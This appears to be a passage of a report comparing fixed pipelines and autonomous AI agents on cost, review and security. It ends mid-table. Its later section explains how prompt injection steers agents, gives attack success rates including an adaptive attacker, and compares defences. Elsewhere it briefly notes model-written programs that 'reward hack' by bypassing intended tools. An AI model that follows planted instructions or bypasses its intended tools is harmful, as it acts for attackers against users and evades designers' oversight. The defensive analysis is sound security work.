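Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, describes such a system for websites. Chundru works at Selfotix, a company, and evaluated the system internally. It works as follows:

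1. Software strips the web page of scripts, styling, images and hidden elements. This shortens the text by up to 85%.
2. A model receives the cleaned page and a plain-language request. In a single call, it writes a blueprint, which is a structured list of actions including any loops and instructions for moving to the next page of results.
3. The model identifies each button or field by a stable label where it can, because a position such as "third item in the list" is more likely to change.
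4. A person reviews the blueprint and can correct or reject it.
5. An ordinary program carries out the blueprint as many times as needed without calling a model.
6. If the program cannot find an element, it stops. A person can correct the blueprint, or the system can send the changed page to the model and ask where the element went. The order of the steps stays the same.

Chundru estimates the saving for a job that collects five details from each of 500 profiles. An agent that reads a 20,000-token page at each of five steps per profile would make 2,500 model calls and cost about $150. Caching, which reuses earlier work on repeated text, might reduce this to $15. A single compilation cost between $0.002 and $0.092 across five models, so the estimated saving is more than 99% even with caching.

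The $150 and $15 are calculations, not bills from actual agent runs, and the comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing the blueprint. Ten minutes of review by an analyst paid $60 an hour adds $10, which removes most of the saving over the agent with caching. But the review happens only once, so the saving grows again if the company runs the blueprint thousands of times.

The model produced a usable blueprint in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting data, 47 of 50 at identifying a website's technology and 8 of 10 at filling in complex forms. Chundru reports that these blueprints then ran correctly 98%, 96% and 95% of the time, respectively. The 95% cannot be a share of eight blueprints, so it must be a share of smaller units, such as individual runs or fields. Some failed blueprints were not valid code, and others selected a prominent item that did nothing when clicked. On the forms, models sometimes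 failed to work out fields that depended on earlier answers.

Chundru also states that small corrections by a person bring reliability close to 100%, but doesn't report how many corrections were made or how long they took. The paper also reports no test results for the automatic repair in step six, and it lists automatic recompilation as future work.

### Recording and replaying

A compiler works from a description of the task, while a record-and-replay system starts from a successful example. Office software has long had macro recorders that copy a person's clicks, but an exact copy fails when the data or the page differs. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which uses a model to generalize the recordings.

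A person or a capable agent does the task while software records each action and the state of the screen. A model then compares the recordings and writes two versions of the procedure. The low-level version is a script with blanks for values that change, such as a name or date. The high-level version is a plan in ordinary language that does not depend on a particular page layout.

When a new case arrives, AgentRR runs the script as a fixed pipeline if the page closely matches the recording. Otherwise, a model works as an agent, following the written high-level plan and choosing the actions. This design allows a large model to record a task and a smaller, cheaper one to repeat it.

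AgentRR also creates check functions, which are tests that each action must pass. A check might block a payment the user has not confirmed, or verify that a form value matches the request. Users can write or inspect these checks.

The evidence for AgentRR is one case study of an online form. A user recorded themselves filling in the form twice, once with the fields in order and once out of order. The system replayed both recordings to check that they worked, and a model wrote the script and the plan. An OpenAI agent had spent about three minutes on the form without finishing it. Feng and colleagues say that AgentRR filled it in quickly, but they report no success rate, time or cost.

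The case study also shows a drawback of relying on past examples. A check rejected an attempt to enter the date after the gate because no recording had used that order, although the form would have allowed it. Such checks prevent some mistakes but will also reject some legitimate cases, so an organisation would need more recordings or a person to handle the rejections.

### Workflows written by models

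Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can write a good workflow. They compared hand-built workflows with an agent on 19 tasks, and the workflows did better. They also had models write workflows for eight of those tasks, using two methods.

One method gives a model that is good at programming records of successful runs and a description of the available tools. The model writes several candidate programs. Software then runs each one on training cases, keeps the best, and sends that program's failures back to the model for another attempt. The program may skip a case, which then goes to a single model call.

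The other method improves a workflow step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the current workflow, its costs and a sample of the cases it got wrong, and proposes a rewrite. The software keeps the rewrite if it gets more training cases right, and otherwise restores the previous version. The process can start from a hand-built workflow or just a set of tools. Its average was highest when it started from tools that a model had derived from earlier runs.

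| Task | Hand-built workflow | Agent | Best machine-written method | Its cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 | $0.21 |
| Tracking moved objects | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.71 | $0.70 |
| Team allocation | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | $1.03 |
| Meeting planning | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | $0.00 |
| Trip planning | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.00 | $0.00 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.74 | $1.44 |
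| Medical scores from formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | $0.55 |
| Medical scores from written rules | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | $0.47 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.76 | $0.55 |

The paper's average cost of $0.73 for the machine-written workflows leaves out the two tasks that cost nothing. With those included, these workflows cost about the same to run as the hand-built ones ($0.49) and half as much as the agent ($1.15).

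Those two tasks, meeting and trip planning, also account for about four-fifths of the machine-written workflows' lead over the hand-built ones. For both, the model wrote ordinary programs that solved the task without using a language model. The programs extracted the details by matching patterns in the text, then searched for a valid schedule. On the other six tasks, the machine-written workflows averaged 0.68 and the hand-built ones 0.63.

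Even that five-point lead is uncertain. The scores for the machine-written workflows come from whichever round did best on the evaluation cases, so they partly reflect luck. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested three machine-written workflows on fresh cases, and their scores were six to eight points lower than on the cases used for selection. The machine-written workflows' 17-point lead over the agent on the six tasks is larger than that drop.

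Across the methods, three of the eight tasks needed no model calls. Kumar and colleagues describe the programs that exploited this as susceptible to "reward hacking", because they bypassed the tools the designers meant them to use. Some ran to hundreds of steps. Most worked on new test cases, and a program that was free to run and always right would be useful to a company. But pattern matching works only while the wording stays simple, and emails from hundreds of suppliers vary more than test questions do. A correct answer also isn't enough if one of the bypassed tools applies a company policy or keeps a record for auditors.

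The methods can also produce poor workflows. On basketball contracts, one method produced a program that got every case right without calling a model. The other, starting from the same hand-built tools, produced a workflow that scored 0.26. An organisation would therefore need good test cases to tell which program to keep.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found a similar benefit with a larger hidden test. They asked strong models to write harnesses that would help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what characters in stories know, believe and want. Each strong model saw 195 sample questions with answers, and the researchers then tested the finished harness on about 3,900. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score across four sets of questions from 0.49 to 0.91.

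Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to a suitable procedure and enforcing the answer format; asking the weak model to reason for longer helped less. As in the scheduling tasks, one of the four sets was so regular that rules could answer all of it. On the other three, Qian and colleagues attribute the gains to a real reduction in how much reasoning the weak model had to do. Most of the remaining errors were on questions about beliefs nested several layers deep or about a person's goals, which are harder to reduce to rules.

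Workflows written by models raise the standard an agent has to meet. Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks building their systems by hand. A model derived a new set of tools for the medical calculations in about ten minutes for about $0.30, though the full process also needs test cases and a person to check the result. At such prices, a company can afford a fixed pipeline for many jobs that would not have justified hiring a developer.

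### Where compiled procedures fail

A compiled procedure cannot handle a task whose steps depend on what the system reads. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find an email from one's boss and do whatever it says. No program written before the email arrives can cover all the possible instructions. The invoice agent that found a message about a supplier's change of name faced a milder version of this problem. A program could search the email archive for a new name, but only if its author had anticipated a name change.

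Such tasks may be less common than they seem. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It found that ordinary code could complete 81% of the tasks without a model during the run. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, but their steps could still be fixed in advance, so none required a new plan. However, these are self-contained tasks written for a benchmark, and a company's inbox probably contains more requests that lead to other requests.

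Chow and colleagues tested the approach by building Baya, a system in which a model writes a program for each request without seeing the live site, and separate software runs it. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. An agent with only a browser completed 55.1%, and an agent that could also use the sites' application programming interfaces (APIs), which are commands that let one program use another without its screens, completed 66.7%.

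Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, while the agent with APIs took 87. Writing a program first is therefore slower for a single request, but a company that reused the program for thousands of similar cases would spend time writing it only once.

Baya also needed a detailed description of every command a site offers, which the researchers prepared by hand. One shop's documentation listed product options as optional, but the site rejected clothing orders without a size and colour. Where a site had no API command for something a person could do on screen, the researchers wrote one. This preparation gave Baya an advantage that the agents may not have fully shared, and it would be expensive for a company with dozens of suppliers' portals. Chundru's method avoids this preparation by reading the page itself, but it does not work on applications that draw their screens as images with no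 readable structure underneath.

Like RPA scripts, compiled procedures can fail silently when pages change. If a supplier's "total" starts to exclude tax, the program will copy a plausible but wrong number into the accounts, and a format check will not catch it. An agent might miss the change too, but it can at least read any explanation on the page.

How much this matters depends on how often pages change and how much a repair costs. Chundru says that major redesigns typically happen once or twice a year and that smaller changes rarely affect the labels a blueprint relies on, but offers no data. Model-written repairs could be much cheaper than the $500 assumed for the clinic. If a repair cost $30, including half an hour of checking by a person, the break-even point would fall from about 3,200 reports between changes to about 190, before counting mistakes. Even the small practice, with 71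 reports a month, would then do better with a script unless the portal changed more than about four times a year.

An organisation can also keep an agent in reserve for inputs that the compiled procedure does not cover. *Auto* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's runs, measures how much of the agent's behaviour is repeatable and compiles that part into a program. It tests each candidate program by replaying recorded runs. When an input looks unlike the earlier ones, a guard passes it to the agent, and the system uses the new run to improve the next version of the program.

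At the clinic's prices, a script that handled 95% of reports and passed 5% to an agent would cost about 3.8 cents per report, compared with 18.7 cents for the agent alone. As in any such arrangement, the saving depends on how well the guard identifies the reports the script can't handle.

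## Cost studies: tokens, review time and upkeep

The break-even calculations so far have treated the cost of an agent's run as known. An organisation can usually estimate a fixed pipeline's running cost from a few cases, because each case goes through much the same model calls. An agent's cost varies far more from run to run, and paying people to check its results and maintain it can cost more than the model.

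### Why an agent's bill is hard to predict

The token bill grows faster than the number of steps because the harness resends the history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and invoice text, and each step adds 1,000. Over n steps, the model reads 2,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens, which is 65,000 for ten steps and 230,000 for twenty. GPT-5.5 cost about $5 per million input tokens in July 2026, according to McKinsey's guide *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). At that price, the input costs 33 cents for ten steps and $1.15 for twenty. Caching lowers both costs, but the history still grows with each step.

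Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use could differ by up to 30 times. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

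Failed runs also add to the cost. All eight models failed on the same 100 problems, and they generally used more tokens on these than on the 230 problems that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep searching because they cannot reliably identify problems they can't solve. The models also systematically underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between their estimates and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

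*TokenCast* (2026) proposes updating the forecast while the agent works, which could help a company stop a run before it becomes expensive. More detailed instructions can also lower costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a coding agent used 29.7% more tokens when given a plain description of the problem instead of a full specification.

When an office handles many cases, the variation in cost between runs largely averages out. Even if the standard deviation of the cost per case equals the mean, the total for 10,000 independent cases will typically be within about 1% of the expected total. A new model version or a harder mix of cases threatens the budget more, because it changes the average cost per case.

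### Cost per completed task

If a share p of a company's attempts succeed, it needs an average of 1/p attempts per completed task. At a cost of k per attempt, each completed task therefore costs k/p on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare models with one another and with a human expert.

When a person checks every attempt at a cost of r, the cost per completed task rises from k/p to (k + r)/p, where k is the agent's cost per attempt and p is its success rate. An agent that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.25 per completed task. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each attempt, that rises to $2.75. Halving the model's price would then save about 13 cents per completed task, while halving the review time would save $1.25.

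Cost per completed task can make the more expensive system look cheaper when people have to finish the failed cases. Suppose one system costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first costs $0.10 per completed task and the second $0.33. But if a person finishes each failed case for $8, the average cost per case is $4.05 with the first system and $1.10 with the second.

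*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that retrying failed cases raises the cost per completed task when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and each attempt costs k. One attempt at each task completes 50% of them. The failures are mostly hard tasks, so retrying each one once brings the total to only 59%, and the cost per completed task rises from 2k to about 2.5k. If every task had a 50% chance, the same policy would complete 75% and the cost would stay at 2k.

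Huang then used recorded runs of the OpenHands agent with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified to estimate the effect of retries. One attempt completed 59.7% of tasks at $0.70 each. Up to four attempts completed 70.0% at $1.32 each. Each additional completed task cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth, so an organisation that would otherwise pay a person $8 per task should stop after three attempts.

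This calculation assumes that the benchmark's tests identify failures at no cost. If human review cost $2 per attempt, even a second attempt would be a poor investment. Only about 16% of second attempts succeeded, so review alone would add almost $13 to the cost of each additional completed task.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

Calling a model more times can often make a system more accurate, but it also costs more. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) therefore argued that researchers should report accuracy and cost together. They re-ran three published systems, LDB, Reflexion and LATS, which improve a model's code by debugging it, reflecting on failures or searching among alternatives. They compared these with simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

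| System | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion, with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Escalation and warming are both short fixed pipelines. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails the example tests. Warming calls GPT-4 up to five times and gradually increases the randomness of its output.

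The Pareto curve, or frontier, joins the systems that give the best accuracy at each cost. Reflexion and LATS are not on it, because warming is cheaper and more accurate. A single call to GPT-4 is cheaper than warming, but it is not on the curve either, because sending about a quarter of the problems to escalation and the rest to warming would cost the same $1.93 and solve more of them, about 91%.

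An organisation can use the curve to rule out poor choices, but it still has to decide how much a correct answer is worth. Each additional solved problem costs about 16 cents when moving from escalation to warming and about $24 when moving from warming to LDB, though LDB's lead of a tenth of a point may not be real. HumanEval's problems are short and come with tests, so retries work unusually well on them.

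The same group later applied this approach to agents on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), testing nine models on nine benchmarks in a total of 21,730 runs. The most expensive model was on the curve in only one benchmark. On a web-browsing test, one pairing of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release, so a company should keep its token counts in order to redraw the curve when prices change.

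### Paying for more calls or more agents

Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, tested whether extra model calls justify their cost. They ran five open-weight models on 200 problems each from competitive programming, chess and mathematics. Their baseline was one call that prompted the model to reason step by step.

The three alternatives were fixed pipelines. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its answer up to twice. In Best-of-N, it writes three answers and selects one. In Debate, two copies of the model answer, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a judge writes the final version. The researchers gave each method the same maximum budget for tuning its prompts. The token multiples below weight output tokens four times as much as input tokens, because output usually costs more.

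| Method | Programming | Chess | Mathematics | Tokens relative to one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 61.5% | 31.0% | 87.9% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 66.1% | 30.7% | 89.8% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Best-of-N | 65.7% | 33.0% | 90.5% | 2.7–3.8 |
| Debate | 63.7% | 31.9% | 89.1% | 3.0–3.4 |

The largest gain was 4.6 points, from Self-Refine on programming. It required about 72,000 extra weighted tokens per problem, or 36 cents at $5 per million. The gain would therefore be worth paying for if a wrong answer cost more than about $8. No method significantly improved the chess results, and Debate did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks.

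The benefit did not grow with problem difficulty, but it varied greatly by model. On programming, Best-of-N raised GLM's accuracy by 18 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4. Part of this difference comes from the baseline, a single call with a tuned prompt. Leins and colleagues tuned the prompts using only DeepSeek, and this raised DeepSeek's single-call score by 10 points but lowered GLM's by 10.5. Compared with a plain prompt, Best-of-N raised GLM's accuracy by only 7.5 points.

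*Do More Agents Help?* compared a single agent with six multi-agent setups. All seven used GPT-4.1, and each attempted 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks three times.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 | 30,937 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 | 37,687 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 | 137,474 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | 44,166 |
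| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 | 12,485 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 | 11,262 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 | 17,137 |

Only EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' instructions as it goes, was more accurate than the single agent. About two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. CAMEL used the fewest tokens per correct answer but got almost a third of the tasks wrong, so it would be a bad choice where mistakes are expensive.

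The ranking changed on GAIA, the test of general assistants. Jarvis answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent. EvoAgent scored 36.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent. These figures come from one run, but they suggest that a company should measure the cost of an arrangement on its own tasks.

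### Writing scheduling programs

*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) compared a single model call with agents. Each system received a description of a factory or warehouse and had to write a program that finds the best schedule, which normally takes a specialist. The agents could look up the scheduling software's documentation. In the two-agent design, one agent wrote the mathematical formulation and the other turned it into code.

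The researchers used three models and six problems, and repeated each combination three times. They ran each program once, without letting the model fix it.

| Design | Programs correct as written | Correct after a person fixes coding errors | Tokens per attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 14.8% | 68.5% | 12,000 | 142 s |
| One agent | 33.3% | 77.8% | 440,000 | 258 s |
| Two agents | 59.3% | 77.8% | 730,000 | 370 s |

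The two-agent design used 66% more tokens per attempt than the single agent but slightly fewer per correct program, about 1.2 million compared with 1.3 million. The single call used only about 81,000 tokens per correct program, but that figure excludes the work of finding and fixing the 85% of its programs that were incorrect.

Token use depended far more on the model than on the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about seven times as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because it consulted the documentation three to four times as often and each lookup sent the history again. For a given model and design, token use varied by a factor of less than 1.8 across problems. The difference in dollar cost may be smaller or larger than sevenfold because the models' prices per token differ.

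This result may not apply to other work. The six prompts were similar in length, and the factory data stayed in a database that the agents did not read. In Bai and colleagues' tests on 500 software problems, the problem that used the most tokens used about seven million more than the one that used the fewest.

### Review and upkeep

McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens 20% to 25%. When agents open accounts for new customers, it expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of runs. McKinsey bases these estimates on its own client work, and it sells advice on adopting AI. Its guide does not include the underlying data.

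One of its examples allows a rough check. A conversational agent that handles 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. At the midpoints, fixed costs are $7,500 a year and each customer adds $2. If oversight makes up about $1.45 of that $2 and experts review 10% to 20% of cases, each review costs between $7 and $15. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 7 to 15 minutes of an expert's time, which is plausible for a bank.

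Other tasks need much less review time. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, allows 20 seconds to inspect each image at $50 an hour, or 28 cents. That figure is also an assumption, so neither source is a substitute for timing a company's own reviewers. The cost also depends on the share of cases that need review. At $10 per review, the difference in review rates between the two equally accurate models in the patient-record audits comes to 96 cents a case.

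McKinsey also reports that companies often have to adjust working agents every couple of days, as models, connected systems and business rules change. With 15 adjustments a month at $60 an hour, upkeep would cost $900 a month if each adjustment took one hour and $3,600 if each took four. The worked example used upkeep costs of $1,000 for the agent and $3,000 for the pipeline, so at four hours per adjustment the agent would no longer be cheaper to maintain. LLM workflows need some of the same adjustments, because they also depend on changing models.

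McKinsey's guide puts the cost of opening an account at $10 to $30, down from $50 to $150. The new process combines five to seven agents with ordinary software and two to four teams of people. Because McKinsey compares it with the earlier process rather than with the best fixed pipeline, it is unclear how much of the saving comes from autonomy.

### When labour costs more than the model

Supporters of agents often argue that model fees are trivial compared with an expert's salary. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues make this case for scheduling programs, which cost roughly $0.30 to $1 each to generate and would otherwise take a specialist considerable effort.

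Their results support it. Coding errors alone made 53.7% of the single-call programs faulty, compared with 18.5% of the two-agent programs. If the two-agent design costs $1 more per program, it saves money when the average repair takes a $60-an-hour specialist more than about three minutes. Most of the faulty programs stopped with an error message or were plainly unusable, so a specialist would usually notice the problem.

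The argument is strongest for skilled work that a company does too rarely to justify building a pipeline, and that an expert can check quickly. A factory that needs 100 such programs a year would spend at most about $100 on model fees. The argument is weaker when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If an expert needs 50 minutes to check a report that would take an hour to write, the agent saves only $10 of labour, before its fee.

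It also fails for high-volume routine work that a script already does, such as fetching reports from the clinic's portal. An agent saves no expert time there, and the script is cheaper to run.

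## Security tests: how much attack surface autonomy adds

The worked example included 50 cents a case for expected attack losses in the agent's cost and nothing in the pipeline's. Security tests support assigning higher expected losses to an agent than to a pipeline when both read text from outsiders, but the pipeline's losses are rarely zero. The tests also show that protecting an agent has drawbacks, mainly that the agent completes less legitimate work.

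### How outside text can steer an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions for the model to follow in material it will read. Because an agent chooses each step after reading the last result, a sentence planted in an invoice can affect every later step, and the attacker may be able to use any of the agent's tools.

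A fixed order of steps prevents most of this. A model that extracts the total from an invoice may still follow instructions planted in the text, but its answer goes to the workflow's predetermined next step. The planted text can't make the workflow search the email archive or send a file to a stranger. If the model's output selects a branch, the attacker can at most change which existing branch the case takes.

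But a fixed order of steps does not stop false data from entering a permitted step. If a workflow reads an account number from an invoice and pays it, a false number sends the money to the wrong account even though every step runs as planned. An RPA script has the same weakness, even though it uses no model. Outsiders can supply data to both designs, and autonomy adds the risk that they also choose the actions.

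### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to stop text an agent reads from triggering harmful actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do. The list below runs roughly from most to least restrictive, which differs from the paper's order.

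Under the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to one of several predefined actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text in the order records can't steer the model because it never reads them. For the same reason, the model can't summarise a document or compare an invoice with a contract.

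In the map-reduce design, a separate model call reads each outside document. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, each call may answer only yes or no, and ordinary code or another model then sends the files marked yes to the accounts department. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file. The design can't handle tasks that depend on free text, such as following up an explanation in a supplier's letter.

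The dual LLM pattern extends this separation to a wider range of tasks. A privileged model chooses the steps and calls the tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model might find an email address in a letter and store it in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to the email tool without seeing the contents. The privileged model can choose its next step using tightly limited answers from the quarantined model, such as a category from a fixed list. It can't respond to anything else in the text, so it could not have detected that a supplier had changed its name.

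In code-then-execute, the model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data. The program can contain loops, branches and calls to quarantined models. Planted text can change the values that pass through the program, but it can't add instructions. Like any compiled procedure, the program fails when the task needs a step its author did not foresee.

Plan-then-execute fixes only the list of tool calls, so the model can still use each result to fill in the details of the next call. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change what the first one says. If the plan doesn't fix the recipient, the entry might change that too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even harmless-looking commands, such as finding and moving files, can do damage when an attacker influences which files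 they act on. Plan-then-execute also can't handle tasks in which one result determines which tool to call next.

Context minimisation guards against a different source of attack, the user's own request. Once the model has turned a customer's question into a database query, the software deletes the question, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone. The customer can no longer talk the chatbot into promising a discount, but the reply can't use anything else the customer said either.

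Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, and coding agents probably lose the most. In the safest design for them, the agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so it loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Free agents also had their clearest advantage in software work, and a company may have to give up much of it if its agent reads code from strangers.

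### Measuring attacks and useful work together

Many security tests use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, and gives an agent 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each attack plants an instruction in material the agent will read. Software then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

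The test produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, and utility under attack is the same share during an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. The scores have to be read together because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but it often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise told their agents to finish every task without requesting confirmation. The resulting scores may overstate the risk for a company whose agent stops to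 ask.

These tests estimate how often attempted attacks succeed, but not how often attacks are attempted. If 5% of attempts succeed and one case in 5,000 contains an attempt, an attack succeeds in one case in 100,000, the figure in the worked example.

### Current models

Newer models resist familiar attacks much better than older ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, a standard attack succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o, 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written for the specific scenarios raised the rates for the two newer models to only 5.6% and 3.0%. The researchers suspect that these models had seen the standard attack in training, and they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against such models.

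Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used a more persistent attacker. An email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tool for sending email, but the user had asked only for a task such as a summary. Attack emails written in advance made the assistant send a message in under 1% of cases. An attacking model that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best of those emails also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

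That attacker knew the assistant's instructions, received detailed feedback and had up to 45 attempts per scenario, advantages that an outsider usually lacks. Still, the gap between under 1% and 96.7% means that a low score on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

*AutoDojo* (2026) provides the closest evidence on autonomy itself, because it grouped tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. In the banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small and contain different tasks, so the nearly fivefold gap is only a rough guide. But it suggests that detailed briefs, which helped Milsom's wealth-management agent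 complete more work, may also make an agent safer.

### Defences that fix the plan first

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) follows the code-then-execute pattern. An interpreter runs the model's program while tracking where each piece of data came from and where it may go. On AgentDojo, CaMeL brings the attack success rate close to zero. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this general kind reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%.

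*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on the assumption that even the descriptions of installed apps may be malicious. A model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, with steps such as "read file" and "send email". The system then matches each step to an installed app, checks that private data will not reach an app without clearance, and runs each step in isolation. In 1,054 attack cases from InjecAgent, another public test, the attacker's app never ran. ACE used the right app in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

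The published results don't include an undefended agent for comparison, so they don't show how much ACE's defenses reduce the work it can complete. InjecAgent's tasks take a single step, so there is nothing to replan. The security score counts only whether the attacker's app ran, so it would miss false data from an app that the plan allowed. In a separate test with multi-step tasks, ACE with GPT-4.1 got the right final result in 80% to 95% of cases and cost 1 to 27 cents per request.

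Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a system that never changes its plan loses little there. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require it. For instance, a shopping site may ask for a code it has just emailed to the user, or a web page may say that the invoice will arrive by email. The agent must follow some outside instructions and ignore others. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a Llama model retrained to resist injection.

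| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | Retrains the model | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the allowed tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
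| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Writes a program first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With all four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. The test's design made this almost certain, because every task needs a step that the user's request does not reveal. DRIFT, which allows justified departures from the plan, kept more than half of GPT-4o's benign utility while stopping nearly all the attacks.

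A company's own work probably falls between AgentDojo, where about 6% of tasks need a new plan, and AgentDyn, where all of them do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) suggests that the share of tasks that need a new plan may be lower than it looks. The researchers applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate software through its screens, and found that a capable model could often plan for the likely situations in advance. Planning ahead was hardest for tasks whose steps depend on data the planner has not seen. If the request doesn't describe the starting state, the planner must write a branch for every possibility, and the number of branches grows exponentially.

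### What a guard costs

A guard leaves the agent free to choose its steps but inspects what the agent reads or is about to do. *AutoDojo* tested the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10% to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks did without the filter.

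Two guards can have very different trade-offs. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) ran a small security model as an agent on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two attacks. One guard used the model's fast classifier, which gives a verdict without writing text, and the other had the same model write out its judgement.

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
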